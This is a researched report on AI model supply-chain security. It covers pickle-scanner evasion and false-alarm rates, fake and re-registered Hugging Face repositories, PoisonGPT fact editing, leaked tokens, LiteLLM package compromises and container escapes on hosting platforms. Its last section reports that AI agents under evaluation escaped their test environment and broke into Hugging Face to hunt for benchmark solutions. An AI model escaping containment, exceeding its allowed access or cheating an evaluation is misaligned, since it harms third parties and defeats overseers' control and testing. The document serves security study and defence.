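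Pradhan and colleagues later tested newer versions of several tools. They devised three kinds of attack and inserted each into 1,000 real models. They also ran the tools on 85 malicious models from Zhao and colleagues' collection, 57 models built with Liu and colleagues' functions, and 3,000 harmless models. ModelTracer in the table is Casey and colleagues' tool, which loads a model and monitors what it does. Weights-only loading is PyTorch's restricted reader, so for it "flagged" means that it refused to load the file.

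| Tool | Older malicious models flagged (of 85) | Models using Liu and colleagues' functions flagged (of 57) | *ShadowPickle* models flagged (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 84 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 63 | 45 | 2,681 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | 85 | 57 | 2,039 | 54 |
| Fickling | 85 | 57 | 3,000 | 2,834 |

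PickleScan and ModelScan caught almost every attack in the older collection and none in the newest. Fickling, the Trail of Bits tool, caught every attack but also flagged 94% of the harmless models. PickleScan raised no false alarms, but the test may have missed some because the researchers had left out any model that Hugging Face's scanners had already flagged.

The researchers also uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face, where four of the five scanners missed all three kinds of attack. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan marked two kinds as suspicious and missed the third. The third also got past weights-only loading in 961 of 1,000 cases, which is worrying because people use weights-only loading to avoid trusting a scanner. These attacks are hard to catch because lists contain names, but the code behind a name depends on what the user has installed, which a scanner on the platform cannot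 check.

Besides loading a file, the victim of these attacks must install a package or download an extra file, typically because the model's page says to. Such requests are familiar, but only 31 of the 3,000 most liked repositories for text-generation models included the usual file listing packages to install. Pradhan and colleagues wrote experimental patches for weights-only loading and Fickling that check whether somebody has tampered with the installed software. They planned to report the attacks to Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits, and described no fixes from those organizations.

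### How many alarms are real

Even a scanner that attackers have not learned to evade would produce mostly false alarms, because malicious files are so rare. Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, which is close to the rate that Zhao and colleagues found. Suppose also that the scanner catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For a million files, the results would be:

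| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged file is malicious is therefore 95 / 10,094, or about 1 in 106. The flag is still informative, since it makes the file about 94 times as likely to be malicious as an average one, but a user who investigated every flagged file would find that nearly all were false alarms.

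Catching more attacks would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Even with perfect detection, it would be about 1 in 101. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 1 in 12.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic for current tools. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%). Excluding the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" lowers the rate only to 22.8%. At 25.1%, with everything else in the example unchanged, about 1 alarm in 2,600 would be real. JFrog (2025) had complained of a "staggering rate of false positives" in existing scanners while promoting its own product, but the later measurements support the complaint.

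Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, found a different trade-off when they tested three scanners at eBay on artificial files. ModelAudit caught all 70 kinds of malicious file but wrongly flagged 60 of the 65 harmless kinds. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, so a score based only on them would have been perfect, but it failed to finish analysing 48 of the malicious kinds. The harmless files that ModelAudit flagged contained custom objects that a cautious scanner might reasonably distrust, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary models is probably lower.

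Adding more scanners does not necessarily help. If a platform shows a warning whenever any scanner flags a file, it can catch more attacks, but it also gets every scanner's false alarms. In Lan and colleagues' test, adding ModelScan and Fickling to ModelAudit caught no additional attacks and removed none of the false alarms.

Liu and colleagues argue that after enough warnings about harmless models, users will stop reading the list of imports. They did not measure users' behaviour, but the argument is plausible because about a third of the scanned pickle files in popular new repositories carry a "caution" label. Users who do read the list may be no better off, since many of the functions that attackers can misuse have innocent-sounding names.

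Scanners that examine how a file uses a function could reduce false alarms. Qin and colleagues built one that simulates the pickle's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then judges each suspicious call in context. On their own test set, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Even at those rates, if 1 file in 10,000 were malicious, only about 1 alarm in 71 would be real.

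False alarms are probably one reason Hugging Face labels files instead of blocking them. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, automatic blocking would remove about 105 harmless files for every malicious one.

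## Impersonated repositories, reused names and stolen access tokens

Scanners examine a file's contents, but people and programs usually choose a model by its name. On Hugging Face, that name consists of an account and a model name, as in `EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B`. An attacker can imitate a trusted name, register one that its owner has given up, or steal an access token with permission to change the real repository.

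### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository, also named `privacy-filter`, that an account called Open-OSS had published. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository page that copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation.

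The copy differed from the original only in telling visitors to download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake training output so that a model seemed to be loading, while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. This step failed without an error message on macOS and Linux, but on Windows it led to further downloads, a request for administrator rights and finally a program that stole data.

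That program collected passwords and session cookies saved in browsers, data from Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and credentials for file transfers and remote logins. It also took screenshots. A stolen session cookie can let a thief into a logged-in account without a password or a second login code. HiddenLayer therefore advised victims to wipe the computer and to use a different machine to change every credential stored on it.

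Safetensors and weights-only loading offered no protection here because the victims ran the script themselves. Scanning was also harder than usual because the program that stole the data was never in the repository, and the attackers could change the command on the outside site without making a new commit. A scanner could have examined only the script, but the script was suspicious in itself because it disguised the address it contacted.

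The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both counts almost certainly inflated. The account names are strong evidence that the likes were inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and 10 fitted neither pattern.

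The evidence that the downloads were inflated is less direct, because HiddenLayer does not show how it was done. But 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is nearly four per second, which is hard to believe for an obscure account, and anyone who faked the likes also had an obvious reason to fake the downloads.

The download figure is therefore an unreliable measure of the number of victims. Only people who ran the script on Windows were at risk, and HiddenLayer does not estimate how many did. The fake popularity probably attracted some real visitors, because it put the repository at the top of a list people use to find new models.

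HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face and published a warning on the afternoon of 7 May. Hugging Face had removed it by early the next morning, Pacific time. By then the attackers had probably been using the platform for about two weeks. Some of the accounts that liked the fake also followed the account anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. These used the names of popular models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and contained a script nearly identical to the fake's, which fetched its command from the same address.

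### False answers without any code

An impostor can also do harm by altering only a model's weights. In an early demonstration, the company Mithril Security uploaded PoisonGPT to Hugging Face in 2023. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and published the result under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h". When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin.

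They made the change with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats one of the model's weight matrices as a store of facts. The matrix takes in a vector representing a subject and outputs a vector encoding what the model has learned about that subject. ROME replaces the matrix *W* with *W* + *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are vectors calculated so that the targeted subject leads to the false answer while the output for other subjects changes as little as possible.

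Huynh and Hardouin then ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. This result is weak evidence, because nobody would expect questions about toxic language to reveal a false claim about the moon. The conclusion is still reasonable, since no benchmark can cover every fact an attacker might change.

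The demonstration harmed few people, if any. People downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, thought most of those who downloaded it knew about the alteration and wanted to study it. The page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the false fact.

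Mithril was also promoting a product that would tie a model cryptographically to its training data and code. A Hugging Face spokesperson called the exercise an advertisement, but agreed that current ways of examining models can miss important aspects of their behaviour.

### Names that their owners have given up

An attacker who takes over an abandoned name can fool even people who would notice the missing letter in EleuterAI, because the name is exactly right. Zhao and colleagues raised the possibility of this attack in 2024. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that it worked against two large cloud services.

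When somebody deletes an account on Hugging Face, its name becomes available again and anyone can register it. Unit 42 illustrates the danger with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images:

1. Other developers write programs that load `DentalAI/toothfAIry` by name.
2. A second company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and transfers the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working.
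3. The administrators delete the old DentalAI account, which they no longer need.
4. An attacker registers DentalAI and uploads a malicious model called toothfAIry. The redirect stops working, and the programs download the attacker's model.

The developers notice no interruption, so they have no reason to check their code. If DentalAI had deleted its account without transferring the model, the programs would have failed until the attacker registered the name, and somebody might have investigated.

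Many people who could be affected by a reused name never visit Hugging Face. Customers of Google's cloud service Vertex AI can deploy Hugging Face models from its catalogue, which marks those that Google has verified as deployable. Unit 42 found several verified models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. Its researchers registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it through Vertex AI. This gave them control of the container that ran the model, but the container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

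They did the same with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent, and obtained the permissions of the machine that served the model. This would have given a real attacker initial access to a customer's Azure environment. Kaggle's catalogue also listed several models with reusable names. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, Unit 42 found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to such models. Some of the names were in places that developers seldom review, such as default settings and example notebooks.

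Google has scanned its catalogue daily since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks the deployment of models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. This should catch most cases, but an attacker who re-registered a deleted name between two scans might go undetected, because the account would exist again by the next scan. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it describes no fix from them and considers the risk unresolved.

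Hugging Face could remove most of the danger by not reissuing the name of any account whose models other people had used. Some new users would not get the name they wanted, but that seems a minor drawback.

### How tokens leak, and what a thief can do with them

An attacker who steals a write token can change the files that other people download from the genuine repository. A stolen read token only lets the attacker copy the owner's private models and datasets, and a fine-grained token made to download one private model can't be used to change a public one.

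Tokens leak mainly because programs need them to run. A developer testing a script may paste a token into the code and later publish the script. Deleting the token in a later commit does not help, since the repository's history still contains it. A token can also end up in a dataset built from code or logs that include it, or in a Space if the owner writes it into the app's code instead of using the secrets setting.

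Tokens can leak through logs even when developers are careful. In March 2026 the LiteLLM project reported a bug in its open-source tool, which lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. The bug could copy users' API keys into spending logs and monitoring data. Intruders can also take secrets from the operator's own systems, as they did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

The best-known count of leaked Hugging Face tokens comes from the security company Lasso Security. In November 2023, its researchers searched public repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub for text in the format of a Hugging Face token, then used Hugging Face's service to check which tokens still worked. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reported 1,681 valid tokens across the two sites. The figure of 1,500 often quoted from the headline is rounded.

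The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of the 1,681 tokens, 655 (39%) had write permission, and 77 of those (under 5% of the total) could write to an organisation's repositories. These 77 covered some of the most important accounts on the platform, including EleutherAI, BigScience (which made the Bloom model) and Meta's Llama account. To demonstrate this access, the researchers created a repository named "test" in Meta's account. They also had write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads, and could have copied over 10,000 private models.

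Lanyado informed the owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled the tokens the same day. The researchers had also found that an old type of organisation token could still read private models, even though Hugging Face had officially retired it. Hugging Face then fixed this.

The count covers tokens exposed at one time, and Lanyado did not report that attackers had used any of them. It is also a poor estimate of the number exposed today, because Hugging Face has since grown from about 500,000 models to more than 3 million and developers may have become more careful.

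### The same weakness in software packages

People who use models also install software packages by name, mostly from the Python Package Index (PyPI). An attacker with a stolen publishing token can replace a package as easily as a model. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its code. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

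The malicious versions searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. One did so as soon as somebody installed it. The other did so only when a program used LiteLLM's server component, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*.

FutureSearch, using PyPI's public download records, counted 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes before PyPI blocked the two versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) later gave more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably more accurate, since it runs the index and had more time to investigate, but its report does not explain the discrepancy. Many of the downloads would have come from automated systems that reinstall their software repeatedly, so the number of victims is smaller than either figure.

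PyPI says such attacks can lead to more attacks, because the stolen secrets may include tokens for publishing other packages. In May 2026, attackers in another campaign published malicious versions of over 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them the official package of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM noted this when it told its own users that they were unaffected.

### Pinning an exact version

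Pinning a model to a specific commit is the most useful protection against an attacker taking over its repository's name. On Hugging Face, a user does this by adding the commit's identifying code to the line that loads the model. The code is calculated from the commit's contents, so an attacker who takes over `DentalAI` cannot upload different files under the old code, and the program stops with an error instead of loading the attacker's model. If somebody uses a stolen token to replace a file in the genuine repository, a pinned program still loads the original because the older commit stays in the repository's history.

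The pin has to refer to a commit, because anyone with write access can move a branch or tag to a different one. Version numbers on PyPI had a similar weakness. Until July 2026, an attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old release, and the file might then have reached people who had pinned that version. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to PyPI developer Seth Larson, quoted in Willison (2026). Users can protect themselves fully with a lock file that records a hash of each package as well as its version.

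Pinning would not have helped anyone who chose the fake Privacy Filter, because its script was malicious from the start.

Many people do not pin. PyPI compared the downloads during the March attack with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, and estimated that 40–50% of installations simply took the latest version. FutureSearch examined the 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM:

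| Versions of LiteLLM that the package accepted | Packages | Could install the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included the malicious versions | 383 | Yes |
| A range that ended before them | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

88% of the packages allowed the malicious versions. Developers were less careless than this suggests, because library authors often accept a wide range of versions on purpose so that their packages work alongside others. Users with a lock file from before the attack were safe even if the packages they used allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

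Comparable figures for models do not seem to be public. Pinning is probably rarer for models, since the usual line of code for loading one contains only its name. Unit 42 found thousands of projects that load models this way, which suggests that many developers do not specify a version.

Pinning also keeps users from getting security fixes automatically. For those who want updates, PyPI suggests waiting, for example, three days before installing anything new, and using a tool that watches for known flaws so that urgent fixes are not delayed. Such a wait would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM releases, which were online for a few hours at most. It would also have protected them from the fake Privacy Filter, but not necessarily from the six related repositories, which dated from two weeks earlier.

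### Signatures and verified accounts

A publisher can sign a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is unchanged and that the holder of the secret key signed it. The check offers little protection unless users know whose signature to expect. For example, Mithril could have signed its altered model as EleuterAI, and the signature would have been valid.

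Signatures are better at exposing a file that someone has slipped in outside the normal release process, as happened to LiteLLM in March. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, by Dholakia, describes the project's response, which included signing its container images and adopting Trusted Publishing. Under Trusted Publishing, PyPI accepts uploads from a project's approved release system and issues tokens that expire quickly, so there is no permanent publishing token to steal. FutureSearch had argued that this would have prevented the March attack, which is probably right.

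On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this to a configuration file that LiteLLM had accidentally made public on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed the mistake and removed the file, but did not cancel the key.

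On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The attacker used that token to steal two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to make the release system take its code from a malicious repository, but could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

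Normally the approval had to come from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

A user who checked the signature on the October release would have found nothing wrong. A signature can confirm only that a file came from the project's release system, not that the people in charge intended to release it. In November LiteLLM switched to signing without a stored key, so attackers no longer have a signing key to steal. Someone who controls the release system could presumably still produce valid signatures.

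The damage was similar to that in March. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the victims' accounts could use.

Verified accounts are a simpler protection, and the most relevant one against imitation. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real EleutherAI account, so a visitor who checks the account name and badge can usually tell the original from a copy. Verification is fairly common among large companies, but many respectable small publishers have no badge, so a missing badge is only weak evidence of fraud. Programs that load a model by name don't check for a badge, and an account keeps its badge even if someone steals its access token.

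### Cancelling leaked tokens

LiteLLM's leaked key worked for 136 days before the attacker used it, and cancelling it at any time in that period would have blocked this route. Automatic cancellation helps because no employee has to remember to do it. Lanyado noted in 2023 that GitHub already cancelled its own tokens when they appeared in public repositories, and urged Hugging Face to scan for exposed tokens and either cancel them or notify their owners.

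Cancelling a token automatically can interrupt a program that depends on it, but that is usually a much smaller problem than leaving the token usable by strangers. A more serious limitation is that a platform can cancel only the tokens it issued, as with the secrets inside a Space. GitHub could not have cancelled the master key that LiteLLM published there, because the key belonged to LiteLLM's own system.

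## Breaking out of the machines that run users' models and apps

Model-hosting platforms run strangers' code on machines that hold credentials. Those credentials can give an attacker much wider access than a stolen token, which usually opens the account of one user or organisation. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly uploaded a model or app of their own and then reached systems that served other customers.

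### What separates one customer from another

Platforms put many customers' containers on the same machine because most models and apps are idle for much of the day, and giving each one its own computer would waste expensive hardware. Programs in different containers have separate files and can't see each other's processes, but they share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that sets up the containers, can let a program escape its container.

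A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container. It imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so code that breaks out of a container inside it still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach other customers. Virtual machines use more memory and usually take longer to start.

Platforms typically manage their containers with Kubernetes, a system that assigns each container to a machine and restarts containers that fail. In Kubernetes, each machine is called a node, and a group of nodes is called a cluster.

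Machines rented from a cloud company can also use the company's metadata service, an internal address that provides a machine with details about itself and temporary credentials for its cloud identity. The machine needs these credentials for jobs such as joining the cluster, but a customer's model normally doesn't need them.

Network rules control which machines and services a container may contact. Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen identity. According to senyuuri's *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, services as different as Hugging Face, Replicate and Google's Vertex AI share much the same base of containers or small virtual machines, a metadata service and an identity supplied by the provider. A mistake at one is therefore likely to turn up at others.

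### Wiz's test of Hugging Face

In April 2024 Wiz published an attack on Hugging Face's hosted inference that had four stages:

1. The researchers copied GPT-2, an old and popular language model, and altered it so that loading it would run their code. They uploaded it as a private model and asked Hugging Face's service for an answer. The service loaded the model, and their code ran inside a container.
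2. The container could reach the metadata service, so the code collected the cloud identity of the machine underneath.
3. That identity let the researchers obtain Kubernetes credentials with the permissions of a node.
4. With those permissions they could list the containers in the cluster and read secrets.

The researchers relied on known weaknesses. They had seen containers with access to the metadata service so often that they had already built a public hacking exercise around the problem. Scanning did not stop them, because Hugging Face would run a pickle model even after labelling it dangerous.

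Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. Its researchers obtained secrets to prove they could move further, but do not describe opening another customer's model.

They also examined Spaces, where running apps were quite well isolated but the machines that built them were less so. From the build machines, the researchers could reach an internal store of container images that served many customers, and they had permission to overwrite every image in it. An attacker could have used this to put malicious code into other people's apps.

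Wiz recommended a setting that stops containers from reaching the metadata service, and a login requirement for the image store. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all issues related to the attack and had segmented the areas where models run. It did not list the individual changes or say whether it had looked for earlier intruders who used the same route. It had also recently become a Wiz customer, which may partly explain why the two accounts are so complimentary.

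### Replicate's shared queue

Replicate, another company that hosts and runs models, had stronger defences in some respects. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers uploaded a container with their own code. The code ran but could not easily escape the container, which had no special privileges on the machine and no Kubernetes identity.

But the container shared a network with a program called director, which Replicate trusted to pass requests to the model. Director had an open, unencrypted connection to a central queue that held many customers' requests. The researchers' code could read this traffic and insert its own commands, so it did not need the queue's password.

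As a test, the researchers picked out a request from a second account of their own and diverted it to their server. They read the prompt and answer, and showed that they could change the answer. An attacker could have read any customer's prompts and results in the same way. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised.

Replicate's staff knew that this traffic needed encryption but thought network isolation gave them time to add it, according to *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke. They had missed that the two containers shared a network. They first worked on encryption, then Wiz suggested a quicker fix, which was to remove the models' privileged access to the network. Replicate finished that fix in less than 24 hours, on 2 February 2024, and had encrypted the internal traffic from its models by 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone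 had exploited the flaw.

The central queue was still there, and Wiz's researchers later reached it by another route. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how they escaped from a Replicate container through a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit and found the queue's password on the host machine. Replicate's earlier repairs could not prevent this because the attackers no longer needed to listen to director's traffic.

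The researchers also exploited the flaw on Paperspace, a service run by the cloud company DigitalOcean. There they found Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. The credentials gave access to customers' secrets, models and source code. The researchers worked with NVIDIA and both operators on fixes.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Wiz had found a way around NVIDIA's first fix a couple of months before announcing the separate toolkit flaw of July 2025. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the later flaw gave a malicious container full control of the machine.

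### The safetensors conversion service

Hugging Face ran a conversion service to help people move from pickle to safetensors. A user named a repository, and the service loaded the repository's PyTorch weights, saved them as safetensors and sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change the owner can accept or reject. The pull requests came from an official account called SFconvertbot. Anyone could request a conversion of any public repository, including somebody else's.

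The service had to load each pickle file to convert it, and it did so without restrictions. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that this was dangerous because the container that loaded the files also held the bot's access token and could send data to outside websites. A malicious model could have sent the token to an attacker, who could then have used the bot's name to propose changes to any repository on the platform.

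Each repository's owner would still have had to accept the change, but many probably would have, because the bot had made 42,657 contributions and nobody can review a file of new weights by eye. Google had accepted the bot's pull request for an image model with over 3.8 million monthly downloads, but rejected a different proposal to edit the model's description.

HiddenLayer argued that an attacker could also have stayed inside the service and altered every model that people converted afterwards. The researchers tested this only on their own Space, which resembled the converter. On the real service, they loaded a malicious model and confirmed that it could contact an outside site, but they did not leak the token.

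Some users had entered their own tokens to convert private repositories. HiddenLayer's press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, describes them as "liable to have had their token stolen". This goes further than the research, which showed that such theft was possible but reported no actual case.

Hugging Face had received a warning about the conversion script almost a year earlier. After auditing safetensors, Trail of Bits reported in its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) that the script loaded PyTorch files unsafely. If Hugging Face used the script on its platform, a malicious model could run code there. The auditors did not know whether it did, so they left the severity undetermined. They suggested adding a warning in the short term and, in the long term, either switching to weights-only loading or removing the script.

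Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and in April 2023 Trail of Bits marked the problem as resolved. The message could help a person who ran the script by hand, but the hosted service converted files without showing it to anyone. Weights-only loading would have blocked the kind of file that HiddenLayer used ten months later, though a more skilful attacker could have bypassed it using the PyTorch flaw found in 2025.

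### Strangers' files beside powerful credentials

In all these cases, code from a stranger's upload could reach a credential it should never have been able to use. A model that answers questions does not need the machine's cloud identity or a connection to all users' requests. The converter did need a token, but only after it had finished with the dangerous file.

The mistake has persisted. The security company SecureLayer7 reports that the intruders who breached Hugging Face in July 2026 took a machine's credentials from the metadata service, this time from a worker that processed datasets.

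Google's Vertex AI had a similar weakness. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026) describes how an attacker could replace a customer's model during upload, in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's systems read it. Once the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and obtained a token with the broadest scope that Google Cloud offers. In a test environment, the researchers used the token to read models from other deployments, list the customer's database tables and view some of Google's internal logs. The models were all in the same Google-managed project, so the researchers did not have access to every customer, as Wiz did at Replicate.

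To fix the flaw, Google made the upload location unpredictable and added a check on who owned it. Unit 42 mentions no change to the token, so an attacker who gets malicious code into a deployed model another way may still be able to use the token. Other ways have been found, including a separate flaw with a similar cause that Google had patched in February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

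Operators may also inherit weak isolation from the companies that rent them hardware. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports tests of 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out graphics processors. One company gave customers a monitoring dashboard whose key could read every other customer's data, including that of banks and a national intelligence agency. At another, the testers used a second account of their own to show that one customer could run code in another's area. One customer on that cluster sold access to AI models, so its users' prompts were also at risk. The article describes the worst cases and does not give the number of companies with each problem.

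### What the remedies cost

In CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*, Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, recommended isolation and segmentation. Some of the most useful isolation and segmentation measures are cheap.

| Remedy | Cost to the operator | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep containers away from the metadata service | Very low, usually a setting | Escape to the machine and collect its identity there |
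| Remove containers' network privileges | Very low (under a day at Replicate) | Escape, or attack a service that the container may contact |
| Encrypt internal traffic and require logins | Moderate (a few weeks at Replicate) | Find a password or key elsewhere |
| Cut each identity's permissions to the minimum | Moderate, and never quite finished | Misuse the permissions that remain |
| Load untrusted files away from all credentials | Moderate, since it may require a redesign | Spoil the result of that one job |
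| Put each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine | Higher, in memory and start-up time | Exploit a flaw in the virtual machine software |
| Give each customer separate hardware | Highest | Leave something behind for the next customer |

Operators have little excuse for skipping the first two. Narrow permissions take more work, but they still limit the damage after every barrier has failed. If the identity that Wiz took at Hugging Face had been unable to read secrets, the attack might have ended there.

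The converter could have worked in two parts. For each job, a container with no token or network access would load the pickle, write out a safetensors file, and then be discarded. A separate program, which never opened the pickle, would check the new file and use the token to send the pull request. Malicious code in a model could then have spoiled that model's conversion, but it could not have stolen the token unless it also escaped from the container.

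For code that may try to escape, Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend virtual machines or gVisor, a tool that takes the place of the kernel for most of a container's requests. Nanos and colleagues found some support for this in 2026, when the toolkit flaw of July 2025 still worked on several services, about a year after NVIDIA had fixed it. The testers escaped from their containers but landed inside a virtual machine. They would have needed another flaw to go further, and did not look for one on those services. In other tests they did break out of virtual machines, so they advise against relying on virtual machines alone.

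Large AI companies often rent whole machines for this reason. That would be far too expensive for a free service with 2 million small apps, and it doesn't solve the problem of machines being reused by different customers. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its container service could have exposed data that earlier customers' programs had left on a disk. Nanos and colleagues add that some network cards contain their own small computer, and wiping the main machine does not clean it.

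### How long publication took

All these researchers told the operators before the public, but only some of the intervals are known. Wiz reported the first Replicate flaw in mid-January 2024 and published it about four months later, in late May (The Hacker News, 2024). Unit 42 took 103 days, from 5 March to 16 June 2026. Nanos and colleagues gave each company 90 days, and none of those deadlines had expired when they published on 30 August. One company needed repeated reminders over a few months. When others were slow or hostile, the testers told those companies' customers and investors.

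SecurityWeek reports that Wiz demonstrated the July 2025 toolkit flaw at a hacking contest earlier that year, before NVIDIA's advisory. HiddenLayer published its Hugging Face findings on 21 February 2024, and Wiz published its own on 4 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. Neither company says when it first contacted Hugging Face, so the time from first contact to publication is unknown in both cases.

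At Replicate and Google, most of the delay before publication came after the repair. Replicate had blocked the attack almost four months earlier, and the delay did its customers little harm because they had nothing to fix. But Google's customers ran the flawed software themselves, often in notebooks and automated systems, and had to install version 1.148.0 to get the complete repair. Google released that version on 15 April, two months before Unit 42 explained why it mattered, and The Hacker News found no public identifier for the flaw that might have alerted customers.

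## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, step by step

Most of the platform attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers, who stopped once they had shown that the attack worked. In July 2026 an intruder combined several of the same weaknesses to attack Hugging Face's live systems for more than two days.

The intruders were AI agents, programs in which a model operates software by itself. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws, when the agents left the company's internal test environment and reached the internet. They apparently inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the exercises, and broke in to look for them.

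The two fullest accounts come from the companies involved. Hugging Face published its timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its staff had recovered logs from an outside server that the agents used as a base and matched them with the platform's own logs, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In August, OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation. The accounts agree on the main sequence but differ on some details, probably because each company could see only part of the activity.

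### Four and a half days

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the incident, contains 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Preparations outside Hugging Face |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
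| 11 July | 7,677 | Entry, and spread to other machines |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

The agents first read files on a Hugging Face worker at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Their last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, so they were inside for nearly 58 hours. Most of what they tried did not work. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, counts only 56 actions that copied data out, about 0.3% of the total.

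### Fourteen tokens in a public dataset

On 10 July an agent found 14 working access tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tokens belonged to Hugging Face users and had write permission. With tokens like these, the agents could upload datasets from existing accounts instead of registering new ones.

A service that accepts a token treats whoever presents it as the token's owner. Hugging Face could have scanned public datasets for its own tokens and cancelled any it found, as Lanyado had urged in 2023. These tokens were in the company's own storage, in a format it knew.

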